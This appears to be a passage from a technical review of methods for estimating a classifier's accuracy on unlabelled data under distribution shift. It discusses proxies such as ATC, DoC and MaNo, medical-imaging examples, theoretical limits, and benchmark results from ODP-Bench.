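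$$0.60\,q+0.02\,(1-q)=0.194$$

which gives $q=0.30$, the correct value. One can then work out the accuracy from the known error rates for each class. The method requires that the source contain every class and that the classifier tell the classes apart to some extent. It also assumes label shift. If a new scanner has changed the false alarm rate, the answer will be wrong.

### Patient groups

A change in the mix of patients can make a proxy inaccurate even if the training data included every group. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on younger patients and 75% accurate on older ones, with an average confidence of 90% in both groups. On source data where a quarter of the patients are older, its accuracy is 90%, so it looks well calibrated. At a hospital where half are older, accuracy falls to 85% but average confidence stays at 90%. Average confidence overestimates accuracy when the group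 with overconfident predictions grows and underestimates it when that group shrinks.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) point out in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that accuracy can also rise at a new site when it has more patients with an easily recognised subtype of the disease. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that demographic shifts changed the performance of chest X-ray classifiers less than scanner shifts did, but the changes varied more and so were harder to predict.

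Groups entirely missing from the source data are a more serious problem. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) explain in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* that softmax confidence reflects how much the classes overlap but is a poor guide to how unfamiliar an image is, so a network can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. They observe that existing proxies tend to overestimate accuracy under natural shifts.

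Garg and colleagues measured the effect of new groups with BREEDS, a benchmark that merges ImageNet classes into broader ones and can keep some of the original classes out of training. They compared targets containing familiar groups with those containing new ones, and applied the same kinds of corruption and natural shift to both. On Living-17, which has 17 broad classes of living things, MAE rose from 4.2 points with familiar groups to 11.4 with new ones for ATC, from 10.5 to 26.1 for average confidence, and from 9.9 to 23.5 for agreement between two models.

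Roschewitz and Glocker address this by counting an image as misclassified if it lies too far from the training images in the network's feature space. They measure its average distance to the 25 nearest training images and set the limit so that 99% of held-out source images pass. Adding this check to ATC reduced its MAE on Living-17 from 18.0 to 15.9 points in their experiments, which used different models from those of Garg and colleagues. The check can also make the accuracy estimate too low, since a model may correctly classify images far from the training set.

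### Equipment

Among natural shifts, new equipment most resembles a synthetic corruption. A noisier scanner blurs the differences between classes, so confidence and accuracy should fall together. In the MOVAL experiments, Li and colleagues found that confidence calibrated on source data remained informative when the scanner, protocol or site changed but the relation between images and correct predictions stayed largely the same.

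A different scanner or laboratory can also make images look different without making them ambiguous. Roschewitz and Glocker plotted the features of tissue images from Camelyon17, whose hospitals stain their slides differently. One region of the plot held many target images and few source images, and the network misclassified most of them. If a network places such a group far on the wrong side of its decision boundary, its confidence will be high. Small edits to the images will not change its predictions, so neighbourhood invariance will also be high. Both proxies will then overstate the network's accuracy.

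### Labelling practice

Label-free proxies do not use the target labels, so when labelling practice changes, their estimates stay the same and the entire change in accuracy becomes estimation error.

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) gives label counts for 650 X-rays from annotators who looked at the images and from others who read the radiologists' reports. The image annotators, after resolving their disagreements, marked fluid around the lungs as present in 136 cases, while the two report annotators marked it in 92 and 93. If a finding missing from a report counts as absent, a classifier that reproduced the image labels perfectly would be at most 93.2% accurate by the first report annotator's labels. A label-free proxy would give the classifier the same score whichever labels were used.

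Such changes also occur in practice. Lasko and colleagues cite a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, that performed worse on a new dataset at least partly because the dataset defined sepsis more carefully. *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* (2019) names the label extraction method as one possible reason classifiers did worse when researchers moved them from one chest X-ray collection to another.

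A model trained under the old labeling rule will usually agree less with labels made under a new one, which makes the proxy's estimate too high. But if the old labels were careless and the new ones are better, measured accuracy can rise, and the estimate will be too low. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without further assumptions, and say that hospitals may have to relabel part of the data.

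### Cues that stop predicting the label

A classifier can also learn to rely on something that only happens to accompany the disease. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model developed on sharp images from a research scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used in hospitals with ordinary scanners and a different mix of ages. Because scanner and age changed together, the model may have learned that image quality predicts cancer. Lasko and colleagues note that a powerful model can detect from an X-ray's pixels which machine took it and learn what the use of that machine implies clinically.

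When a cue that a model relies on stops predicting the label, accuracy falls, but the cue is still in the image and can keep confidence high. Two models trained on the same source may both rely on the cue, so they agree on the same mistakes. Small edits to the image may also leave the cue intact. Most proxies will therefore tend to overestimate accuracy.

Garg and colleagues' toy problem, which has one reliable and one misleading feature, shows how ATC can avoid this error under the right conditions. The reliable feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and its size measures how clear the case is. The misleading feature is either +1 or −1 and usually matches the class.

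In an invented example, the size of the reliable feature is spread evenly between 1 and 11, and the misleading feature matches the class in 80% of source cases. The classifier adds the reliable feature to five times the misleading one. The sign of the total determines the prediction, and a total further from zero means higher confidence.

The classifier is wrong only when the misleading feature doesn't match the class and the reliable feature is smaller than 5. The misleading feature doesn't match the class in 20% of source cases, and the reliable feature is smaller than 5 in 40% of those, so the source error is 8%.

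ATC then needs a threshold with 8% of source cases below it, a condition met by totals between −2 and 2. This range covers mismatched cases with sizes from 3 to 7, which are also 40% of the mismatched cases. The errors have sizes from 1 to 5, so ATC misses those between 1 and 3, but it offsets this by wrongly counting the correct predictions between 5 and 7 as errors.

If the misleading feature matches the class in only half of the target cases, there are more mismatched cases, but the distribution of sizes among them stays the same. The true error and the share below the threshold both rise to 20%. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is consistent here (its estimate converges on the true accuracy as the data grow) for any linear classifier with a positive weight on the reliable feature.

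Now suppose the reliable feature in the target only reaches 6, perhaps because patients come in earlier, with fainter signs of disease. The model still makes errors when the feature is between 1 and 5, which now covers 80% of the mismatched cases. Its low-confidence range now runs only from 3 to 6, which covers 60%. ATC therefore overestimates accuracy, because most of the correct predictions it used to count as errors are gone, while the errors it misses remain.

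| Data | True accuracy | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 92% | 97.2% | 92% | 92% |
| Target, cue matches in half of cases | 80% | 93.2% | 87.9% | 80% |
| Same target, reliable feature only reaches 6 | 60% | 89.4% | 84.2% | 70% |

ATC can remain accurate when the range narrows. In this example, its estimate would still match true accuracy if the upper limit fell from 11 to 7, because there would still be as many errors as low-confidence cases. But if the target lacked the faintest cases, those with sizes below 3, ATC would estimate 75% when true accuracy was 87.5%.

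Garg and colleagues' proof also implies that ATC needs more labelled source data when the cue is stronger, because only the cases where the cue doesn't match the class help to place the threshold. With 100,000 labelled source cases, their bound on ATC's error, which holds with 95% probability, is 1.6 points if the cue matches the class 80% of the time and 7.1 points if it matches 99% of the time.

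### Why unlabelled data cannot determine accuracy

Garg and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Suppose someone knows exactly the source distribution of inputs and labels and the target distribution of inputs. Without further assumptions, this information determines the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if it also determines the probability of each label given each target input.

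Anyone who knows the label probabilities can calculate the accuracy of any classifier, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities, $P$ and $P'$, both fit everything known. Consider a classifier that predicts 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under $P$ than under $P'$, and 1 wherever it is less likely. Wherever $P$ and $P'$ differ, this classifier is wrong more often under $P$. It therefore has two possible accuracies, and the data can't determine which is correct. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier, which also depends on the label probabilities.

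A small example shows how far apart the possible values can be. It has only two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which are equally common in the source. Label 1 has probability 0.9 at $a$ and 0.2 at $b$. The classifier predicts 1 at $a$ and 0 at $b$, so its source accuracy is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8=85\%$. In the target, 80% of inputs are $a$.

Under covariate shift, the label probabilities at $a$ and $b$ stay the same, and target accuracy is

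$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.8=88\%$$

Under label shift, the frequency of each input within each class stays the same. In the source, $a$ makes up 9/11 of the inputs with label 1 and 1/9 of those with label 0. For $a$ to make up 80% of the target, the share of label 1, $q$, must satisfy

$$\tfrac{9}{11}\,q+\tfrac{1}{9}\,(1-q)=0.8$$

which gives $q=0.974$. The classifier is right on 9/11 of the inputs with label 1 and 8/9 of those with label 0, so its accuracy is

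$$0.974\times\tfrac{9}{11}+0.026\times\tfrac{8}{9}=82\%$$

Under concept shift, accuracy can take other values. If the annotators become stricter and give label 1 to only 70% of the inputs at $a$, accuracy is 72%. If the labelling rule can change without limit, accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100%.

| Kind of shift | Label 1 at $a$ | Label 1 at $b$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 90% | 20% | 88% |
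| Label shift | 99.6% | 88.6% | 82% |
| Concept shift (stricter rule at $a$) | 70% | 20% | 72% |

The source data, the classifier and the unlabelled target inputs are identical in all three rows, so a proxy must produce the same accuracy estimate for each. If the classifier is calibrated on the source, average confidence and DoC give 88%, which is correct only under covariate shift. COT gives 68%, which is too low in all three.

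It follows directly that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, which Garg and colleagues state as a corollary. A method that is right under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift whenever the classifier's accuracy differs between the two. They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. A sign error in their derivation leads them to state that the two accuracies differ for every classifier, but they are equal if the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier divides them at the midpoint. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the accuracies differ.

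Knowing how the labels were produced can help readers choose between the rows. Castro and colleagues distinguish labels that annotators assign by looking at an image from labels that record a cause of its appearance, such as a biopsy result. Covariate shift is a natural assumption for the first kind and label shift for the second. Labels taken from radiology reports can be hard to classify, because the radiologist may also have seen blood test results.

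The hospital might also know from other records how common the disease is. In the example, label 1 makes up 76% of the target under covariate shift and 97% under label shift, so a rough figure would be enough to tell them apart. It would not rule out concept shift. Even if the hospital knew the share was exactly 76%, accuracy could still be anywhere from 56% to 96%.

Real shifts may also combine several of these changes. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are insufficient for common tasks, and studies a broader assumption that covers both. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* considers population changes and data quality problems that occur together.

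### Why a proxy may still work

These results rule out a proxy that works under every conceivable shift, but hospitals and cameras produce only some of those shifts. A proxy may still estimate accuracy well if labelling rules stay stable and the model's confidence still separates easy cases from hard ones.

Some label-free accuracy proxies have worked well on natural shifts. In Garg and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, entropy-based ATC with temperature scaling had an MAE of 0.8 points on natural variants and 4.9 on corrupted images. The proxy tested by Larrea and colleagues also ranked chest X-ray models well across hospitals, though only when pneumonia was equally common in source and target. On skin lesions, however, Li and colleagues found in 2022 that ATC's MAE was higher on images from other institutions (7.1 points) than on corrupted images (3.4 points).

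In the MOVAL paper, Li and colleagues list conditions that would allow a bound on the estimation error, such as a limit on how far the distribution of confidence scores can move between source and target. They leave the formal treatment to future work and state as an assumption that calibration transfers from source to target. They also tell users to make sure that the labelling rule and the patient population have not changed, but users cannot detect a change in the labelling rule from unlabelled images. If the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed, they recommend labelling a small sample of target images to check the estimate.

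## Fitting proxies on corrupted images

Researchers can use corrupted images to fit or tune a proxy as well as to test it. Some proxies produce a score that a regression has to convert into an accuracy, and researchers often fit that regression on altered images because these already have labels. Other proxies have settings to choose, such as a threshold or an exponent. If researchers both fit and test a proxy on corrupted images, a low error shows only that the proxy carries over from some corruptions to others.

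### Learning accuracy from altered copies

An early version of the regression approach is Deng and Zheng's *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2021). It starts from a labelled seed set, which comes from the same source as the training images but shares no images with them. The steps are:

1. Make many altered copies of the whole seed set. For each copy, place the objects on a random patch of some other photograph, then apply three of six changes (contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and shifting the image sideways or up and down) at random strengths.
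2. Run the classifier on each copy and compute its accuracy from the seed labels, which the changes leave intact.
3. Measure how far each copy lies from the training images.
4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from that distance.
5. Measure the same distance for the unlabelled target images, and use the regression to estimate accuracy there.

The distance is the Fréchet distance between two sets of image features, which come from the classifier's second-to-last layer:

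$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_S$ and $\Sigma_S$ are the mean and covariance of the training images' features, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are those of the new set. The distance is zero if the means and covariances match. Across the altered copies, its rank correlation with accuracy was about −0.91 for both handwritten digits and photographs.

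Deng and Zheng fitted two kinds of regression to predict accuracy. The first was linear and used only the Fréchet distance. The second was a small neural network that also used the mean features and a summary of the covariance. For comparison, they counted the target images with confidence above a fixed threshold. They tested all three methods on two real datasets of digits, using a classifier trained on MNIST, and three real datasets of photographs in 12 classes.

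| Test set | True accuracy (%) | Share with confidence above 0.8 (%) | Line (%) | Network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 8.0 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1 | 37.2 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 90.8 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

On digits, the network's root mean squared error (like MAE, but giving more weight to large errors) was 1.5 points, far below 9.9 for the line and 22.7 for the threshold. On photographs, however, the threshold of 0.8 had the lowest error, at 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the network and 8.6 for the line.

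Deng and Zheng object that nobody could have known to set the threshold at 0.8 without target labels, and at 0.9 the error on photographs rises to 7.0 points. They also report an error of 1.49 for a threshold of 0.7, but the error calculated from their estimates for the three datasets is 3.6. ATC, which Garg and colleagues published a year later, partly addresses the objection by setting the threshold on labelled source images.

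The line's worst estimate for photographs was on Caltech, where it was 13.6 points too low. Caltech pictures have plain backgrounds and prominent objects, so they are easy to classify, but their Fréchet distance is large because they look very different from the cluttered scenes in the training set. The line was fitted to altered copies, where a larger distance nearly always meant harder images, and that relationship fails on Caltech. The network's estimate, which used more information about the images, was only 4.0 points too low.

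Deng and Zheng also tested the network on alterations they had not used for fitting, such as shearing and cut-out patches. They applied these to the three photograph datasets, and the network's errors stayed below 6 points on all six altered versions. But the approach assumes that the alterations used for fitting can approximate real variation. Deng and Zheng warn that if a target set contained entirely different classes, or only ambiguous images, the regression would still produce an estimate, but it would be wrong.

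Each classifier also needs its own regression, since both its features and its accuracies are specific to it. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Learning to Evaluate* by training one estimator on a pool of reference models, treating each model as a separate task so that the estimator can adapt quickly to a new one.

The fitting images are still synthetic, but more varied than images corrupted with noise or blur. A generative image model edits photographs by changing the lighting, surface materials, camera position, background or context, such as the weather. A mild shift uses one kind of edit and a strong one at least three. Another model then checks that each image still matches its label. This keeps the labels reliable, but it may also remove images that are hard to recognise, which a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

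### From corruptions to natural shifts

Guillory and colleagues tested whether a regression fitted on corruptions works on natural shifts. They used 12 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to large residual networks, including three trained to resist corruptions. For each model, they fitted a line to predict the drop in accuracy between source and target from a score. The scores included DoC, the Fréchet distance and several other measures of distribution shift.

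A proxy could look good just because the fitting and test sets contained similar corruptions. To limit this leakage, Guillory and colleagues divided the ImageNet-C corruptions into two groups, keeping those known to be similar together. The fitting group contained noise, weather and digital corruptions, and the held-out group contained blurs and the four extra types. The separation was incomplete because one of the extra types is speckle noise, and the fitting group had three other kinds of noise.

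They then tested the fitted lines on the held-out corruptions and on six natural test sets: three versions of ImageNet-V2, a set of video frames, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition. The table gives MAE in percentage points, averaged over the models. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is the distance between the average features of the source and target sets. The discriminator score measures how well a simple classifier tells source images from target images.

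| Method | Held-out corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy stays the same | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence, no fitting | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| DoC, no fitting | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| DoC, fitted | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Fréchet distance, fitted | 3.9 | 11.3 |
| MMD, fitted | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Discriminator score, fitted | 4.2 | 20.7 |

On held-out corruptions, DoC and the Fréchet distance tie, and every fitted method in the table beats average confidence. On natural shifts, DoC's error is less than half that of the Fréchet distance, and none of the three distance measures beats average confidence, which requires no fitting. Guillory and colleagues note that testing on corruptions alone might never have revealed how much better DoC generalises.

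A proxy that correlates strongly with accuracy loss can still estimate it poorly. When results for all models on the natural sets are pooled, the discriminator score correlates with accuracy loss more strongly than the Fréchet distance or MMD does, but its estimates are the worst of the three and barely better than assuming that accuracy stays the same. The correlation measures how closely the natural results fit their own best line, whereas the estimates come from the line fitted to corrupted images. The two lines can differ because a discriminator can easily tell drawings from photographs, for instance, whether or not the classifier makes more errors on the drawings.

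Fitting did help DoC, cutting its error on natural shifts from 7.2 to 5.0 points in the experiment. Suppose a model with 80% source accuracy loses 6 points of confidence for every 10 points of accuracy it loses on corruptions, and its confidence falls by 9 points at a new hospital. DoC without fitting estimates 71% accuracy, whereas the fitted line scales the loss up to 15 points and estimates 65%. The fitted estimate is right if overconfidence grows at the hospital as it did on the corruptions.

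This is the best evidence for fitting on synthetic images. Labelled corrupted images are easy to produce, and lines fitted on them reduced DoC's error on images of a different kind. However, the six natural test sets cover a narrow range of shifts. Three are versions of ImageNet-V2, two consist largely of artwork, and none involves a new hospital or scanner.

Fitting lines in the other direction, on the natural sets, raised DoC's error on the group of blurs and spare types from 4.3 points with no fitting to 9.6. The drop in accuracy that accompanies a given drop in confidence therefore differs between the two kinds of shift, and the gain from fitting on corruptions depends on the size of that difference.

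In a related test of MaNo, Xie and colleagues fitted a line on ImageNet-C and used it to predict accuracy on ImageNet-V2 images altered by ten new corruptions, chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. MaNo's results stayed close to the fitted line, while average confidence and the dispersion score followed a different trend on the new images. The test separates the proxies better than a single set of corruptions would, but all its images are corrupted, so it doesn't show whether the line would hold for unaltered photographs from a new source.

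### Where the fitted lines fail

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that its creators selected because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. The 12 models lose an average of 87 points of accuracy on it, far more than on either group of shifts used for fitting. Guillory and colleagues report an MAE for DoC of 38.9 points with lines fitted on corruptions and 29.3 points with lines fitted on natural shifts. Average confidence is off by 47.6 points.

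Natural fitting data therefore helped, but an error of 29 points is still too large for most uses. Photographs chosen because a model got them wrong are also not typical of what a hospital or camera would supply. The result is better evidence of how far a fitted line can extrapolate than of the error to expect in ordinary use.

A more practical problem is that fitting DoC helped much less for models trained on distorted images. Fitted DoC improved on average confidence for every model except one. That model combined another augmentation method with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training photograph to make a model more robust.

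Guillory and colleagues suggest an explanation. They compared corrupted images with clean source images, but a model trained with AugMix has also seen distorted images, so the measured differences may not reflect how unfamiliar the corruptions are to the model. Their accuracy figures fit this explanation. An ordinary ResNet-50 loses 37 points on corruptions and 25 on natural shifts, while the model with both augmentation methods loses 20 on each. Anyone fitting a proxy on corruptions should therefore first check whether the model was trained on similar ones.

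Garg and colleagues kept the corruptions the same but changed the groups within the classes. On the BREEDS benchmark, they fitted a line for DoC on labelled test sets containing familiar groups, those seen in training, then used it on sets containing groups left out of training. Of the 99 test sets for familiar groups, 95 were corrupted and four were natural, so corruptions largely determined the line.

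On Living-17, fitting reduced DoC's MAE on new groups from 24.41 to 13.26 points. ATC, in the version that uses maximum confidence, reached 10.22 with no regression. An appendix gives slightly different figures for Living-17 and adds the other three datasets:

| Dataset | ATC, no fitting | DoC, fitted | DoC, no fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 22.2 |
| Entity-30 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 24.7 |
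| Living-17 | 10.1 | 13.7 | 24.3 |
| Nonliving-26 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 29.9 |

Garg and colleagues emphasise that ATC does better than fitted DoC without needing labelled shifted data. This holds on three of the four datasets, though by only 0.6 points on Entity-13, while fitted DoC does better on Nonliving-26. Fitting does help DoC, removing between 39% and 61% of its error, but the experiment shows that another proxy can achieve about as much without it.

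The remaining errors are large, from 8.6 to 18.1 points, even though the fitting and test sets had the same types and strengths of corruption and only the groups were new. A hospital could therefore reproduce its scanner's noise perfectly when fitting a proxy and still get poor estimates if its patients differ from those in the source data.

Garg and colleagues also object, more generally, that simulating useful fitting sets requires knowing in advance what kind of shift to expect, which is often unknown before deployment. Their method avoids simulated shifts, but it still assumes that the source threshold suits the target.

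### How researchers choose a proxy's settings

A proxy that needs no regression may still have settings that researchers chose using labelled test sets. Average confidence, the nuclear norm and COT have no numerical settings in their basic form. The table shows how researchers chose the settings of some other methods.

| Method | Setting | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | Confidence threshold and temperature | Labelled source images |
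| ATC | Maximum confidence or negative entropy | No choice made; the paper reports both |
| Importance weighting, as a rival to ATC | Number and type of bins | Best results "overall", with no dataset named |
| GdScore | Provisional labels and training loss | Options compared on seven benchmark datasets |
| MaNo | Exponent, approximation and switching threshold | Fixed for all experiments, with support from tests on benchmark datasets |

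ATC's threshold and temperature depend only on source data, so no target labels can leak into them. Garg and colleagues also state that they did no hyperparameter tuning and used standard training settings. The exception is importance weighting, a competing method, for which they tried several ways of grouping the images and kept the one that worked best. This favours importance weighting, so it does not exaggerate ATC's advantage.

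A user of ATC still has to choose between maximum confidence and negative entropy, and corrupted images can point to the wrong one. With a DenseNet on ImageNet, after temperature scaling, the two versions have these errors:

| Version of ATC | MAE on corruptions | MAE on natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Negative entropy | 4.9 | 0.8 |

Maximum confidence has the lower error on corruptions, but choosing it for that reason would make the error on natural shifts almost three times as high as with entropy. The ranking also reverses with a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, entropy is slightly better on both kinds of shift, so there is no simple rule for which version to prefer.

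Xie and colleagues compared different ways of assigning provisional labels, and different losses, for GdScore on datasets covering corruptions, natural shifts and new subpopulations. These comparisons show how much each choice matters, but the same kinds of benchmark are also used to compare GdScore with competing methods, so the final results are not a fully independent test of those choices.

The clearest example is MaNo's switching threshold, which decides whether the proxy uses ordinary softmax probabilities or its slower-growing alternative. Xie and colleagues set it to 5 in every experiment. In an appendix they report how R-squared changes with the threshold for a ResNet18:

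| Dataset | Threshold 0, 1 or 3 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 7 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (corrupted) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Office-Home | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.777 |
| PACS | 0.541 | 0.827 | 0.827 |

Of the six threshold values tested, only 5 gives the best result on all three datasets. The choice affects MaNo's ranking among the proxies. On PACS, its R-squared is well above those of average confidence (0.594) and the nuclear norm (0.609) for the same network when the threshold is 5, but would be lower than both at 0.

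Xie and colleagues also justify choosing 5 theoretically, using Chebyshev's inequality. Under this inequality, a random quantity lies more than five standard deviations from its mean at most 4% of the time. This does not single out 5 as the right cut-off, because MaNo compares 5 with the raw value of its confidence measure, not with its distance from the mean in standard deviations. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is partly heuristic and that the best threshold may depend on the model and the data.

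The support for the threshold therefore comes mainly from labelled results on Office-Home and PACS, two of the four natural benchmarks in the paper's main comparison. MaNo's high scores there may be partly due to a threshold that suits those datasets. This is less of a concern for its results on DomainNet and the cell images, because the threshold table does not include them.

Xie and colleagues suggest that users with several labelled validation sets could use them to choose the threshold. Corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 would not help them choose, because R-squared on those sets is 0.995 at every threshold tested.

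## Ten proxies on 29 shifted datasets

Papers that introduce a proxy each choose their own models, test sets and measures, so their results are hard to compare. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues tested ten proxies under one protocol, on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted test sets. The averages support their conclusion that proxies work on corruptions but not on natural shifts. Individual test sets often don't fit this pattern. One natural set is as easy for the proxies as any corrupted set, and two corrupted sets are fairly hard. The worst failures also have a more specific cause than the shift being natural.

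### The design of the benchmark

Yu and colleagues trained 57 networks on CIFAR-10 and 108 on CIFAR-100, covering many architectures with three random seeds each. For ImageNet they used 109 ready-made networks from Torchvision, a public software library. For collections divided into domains, such as PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), they held out one or two domains as the target and trained 30 models on the rest. These models cover only two architectures, each with three kinds of pretraining and five seeds.

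Three of the test sets come from research on subpopulation shift. Each contains only the group that earlier studies had found hardest: waterbirds photographed on land (Waterbirds), men with blond hair (CelebA) and ill women (CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection).

Yu and colleagues call a proxy "effective" on a test set if its rank correlation with accuracy across all the models exceeds 0.7. The table shows six of the ten proxies on 13 of the sets, and its last column gives the number of effective proxies out of all ten. NI stands for neighbourhood invariance.

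| Shift | Test set | ATC | DoC | Nuclear norm | NI | Agreement | COTT | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| | CIFAR-100-C | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 9 |
| | ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| | TinyImageNet-C | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Reproduction | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 4 |
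| | ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Style | PACS | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 5 |
| | Office-Home | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 5 |
| | DomainNet | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Background | NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| Worst subgroup | Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.45 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
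| | CelebA | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| | CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.75 | 0.33 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

On average, 6.0 of the ten proxies are effective (above 0.7) on the four corrupted sets and 3.1 on the other 25. The published counts give 3.2 for the latter because they list three effective proxies each for the text datasets Amazon and CivilComments, though only two values exceed 0.7 on each. A slightly higher cut-off would lower some counts, such as the one for CIFAR-10.1, where ATC and COTT pass with 0.717 and 0.718.

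Averaging each proxy's correlations shows where the losses occur:

| Proxy | Four corrupted sets | Three worst-subgroup sets | Other 22 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| COTT | 0.91 | −0.85 | 0.73 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.75 | −0.32 | 0.59 |
| COT | 0.76 | −0.89 | 0.45 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Dispersion score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
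| MaNo | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| DoC | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Meta-distribution energy | −0.60 | 0.07 | −0.36 |

ATC averages 0.65 over all 25 uncorrupted sets. The worst-subgroup sets lower COTT's average most, from 0.73 to 0.54 over all 25. Yu and colleagues name ATC, neighbourhood invariance, agreement and COTT as the best overall. These four use quite different ideas, so the results don't favour one line of research.

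Meta-distribution energy distorts the benchmark's averages. It correlates negatively with accuracy on 23 of the 29 sets, including CIFAR-10-C, where the correlation is −0.83 and reversing the proxy's sign would give a good ranking. Excluding it raises the average over proxies on CIFAR-10-C from 0.75 to 0.92. Corrupted sets have a higher average than the other sets whether it is included (0.63 versus 0.36) or excluded (0.76 versus 0.43).

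### Are natural shifts harder?

The fairest comparison tests the same 57 CIFAR-10 networks on one corrupted set and four uncorrupted ones. Two of the uncorrupted sets, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, are attempts to repeat the original data collection, and the other two, CINIC-10 and STL-10, draw on other images. Nine proxies are effective on the corrupted set and four on each of the others. Yu and colleagues' conclusion clearly holds in this comparison, although a narrow range of accuracies on the uncorrupted sets might account for part of the drop. CIFAR-10.1 also has only about 2,000 images, so at a true accuracy of 85%, a measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.8 points, enough to change the ranking of models that are nearly equal.

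ImageNet gives a different result. The same 109 networks face two corrupted sets and six others:

| Test set | Content | Mean rho of ten proxies | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Objects from unusual viewpoints | 0.62 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruptions | 0.58 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Repeated data collection | 0.57 | 5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.56 | 4 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | Art, cartoons and toys | 0.49 | 4 |
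| TinyImageNet-C | Corruptions on small images | 0.47 | 2 |
| ImageNet-Vid | Video frames | 0.33 | 3 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs an earlier model got wrong | 0.27 | 1 |

On average, 6.0 of the ten proxies are effective on the corrupted sets, but 18 of the 24 effective results come from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. On the remaining corrupted sets, the average is 3.0, compared with 3.7 on the sets without synthetic corruptions.

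To save computing time, Yu and colleagues used only level 5, the most severe, of ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C, while their CIFAR sets contain all five levels. They also measured neighbourhood invariance at each level on both ImageNet sets, and its correlation with accuracy fell as severity rose. If other proxies behave the same way, including milder levels would have raised the scores on corruptions and widened the overall gap. TinyImageNet-C has a further complication because its images are only 64 by 64 pixels, while the networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

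Yu and colleagues acknowledge that severity cannot be the whole explanation. Many proxies rank models well on ObjectNet and NICO++, even though both datasets also differ strongly from their source data.

### Concept shift and the case of NICO++

NICO++ contains photographs of 60 classes in six settings: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. Models train on four settings and are tested on the other two. Nine of the ten proxies are effective. The exception is meta-distribution energy, which has a rho of −0.78.

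Yu and colleagues suggest that this shift is mainly covariate shift. A new background changes which images occur but hardly changes the correct label for a given image. They cite earlier measurements in which NICO++ had more covariate shift and less concept shift than comparable datasets. This explanation is consistent with the theory, which allows accuracy to be estimated under covariate shift.

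But only two proxies are effective on TinyImageNet-C, even though it keeps the label of every photograph, so stable labels are not enough to make proxies work. Yu and colleagues also propose concept shift as the explanation for only one dataset, and only after seeing the results. They do not measure concept shift on the other 28 datasets or check whether it predicts where proxies fail.

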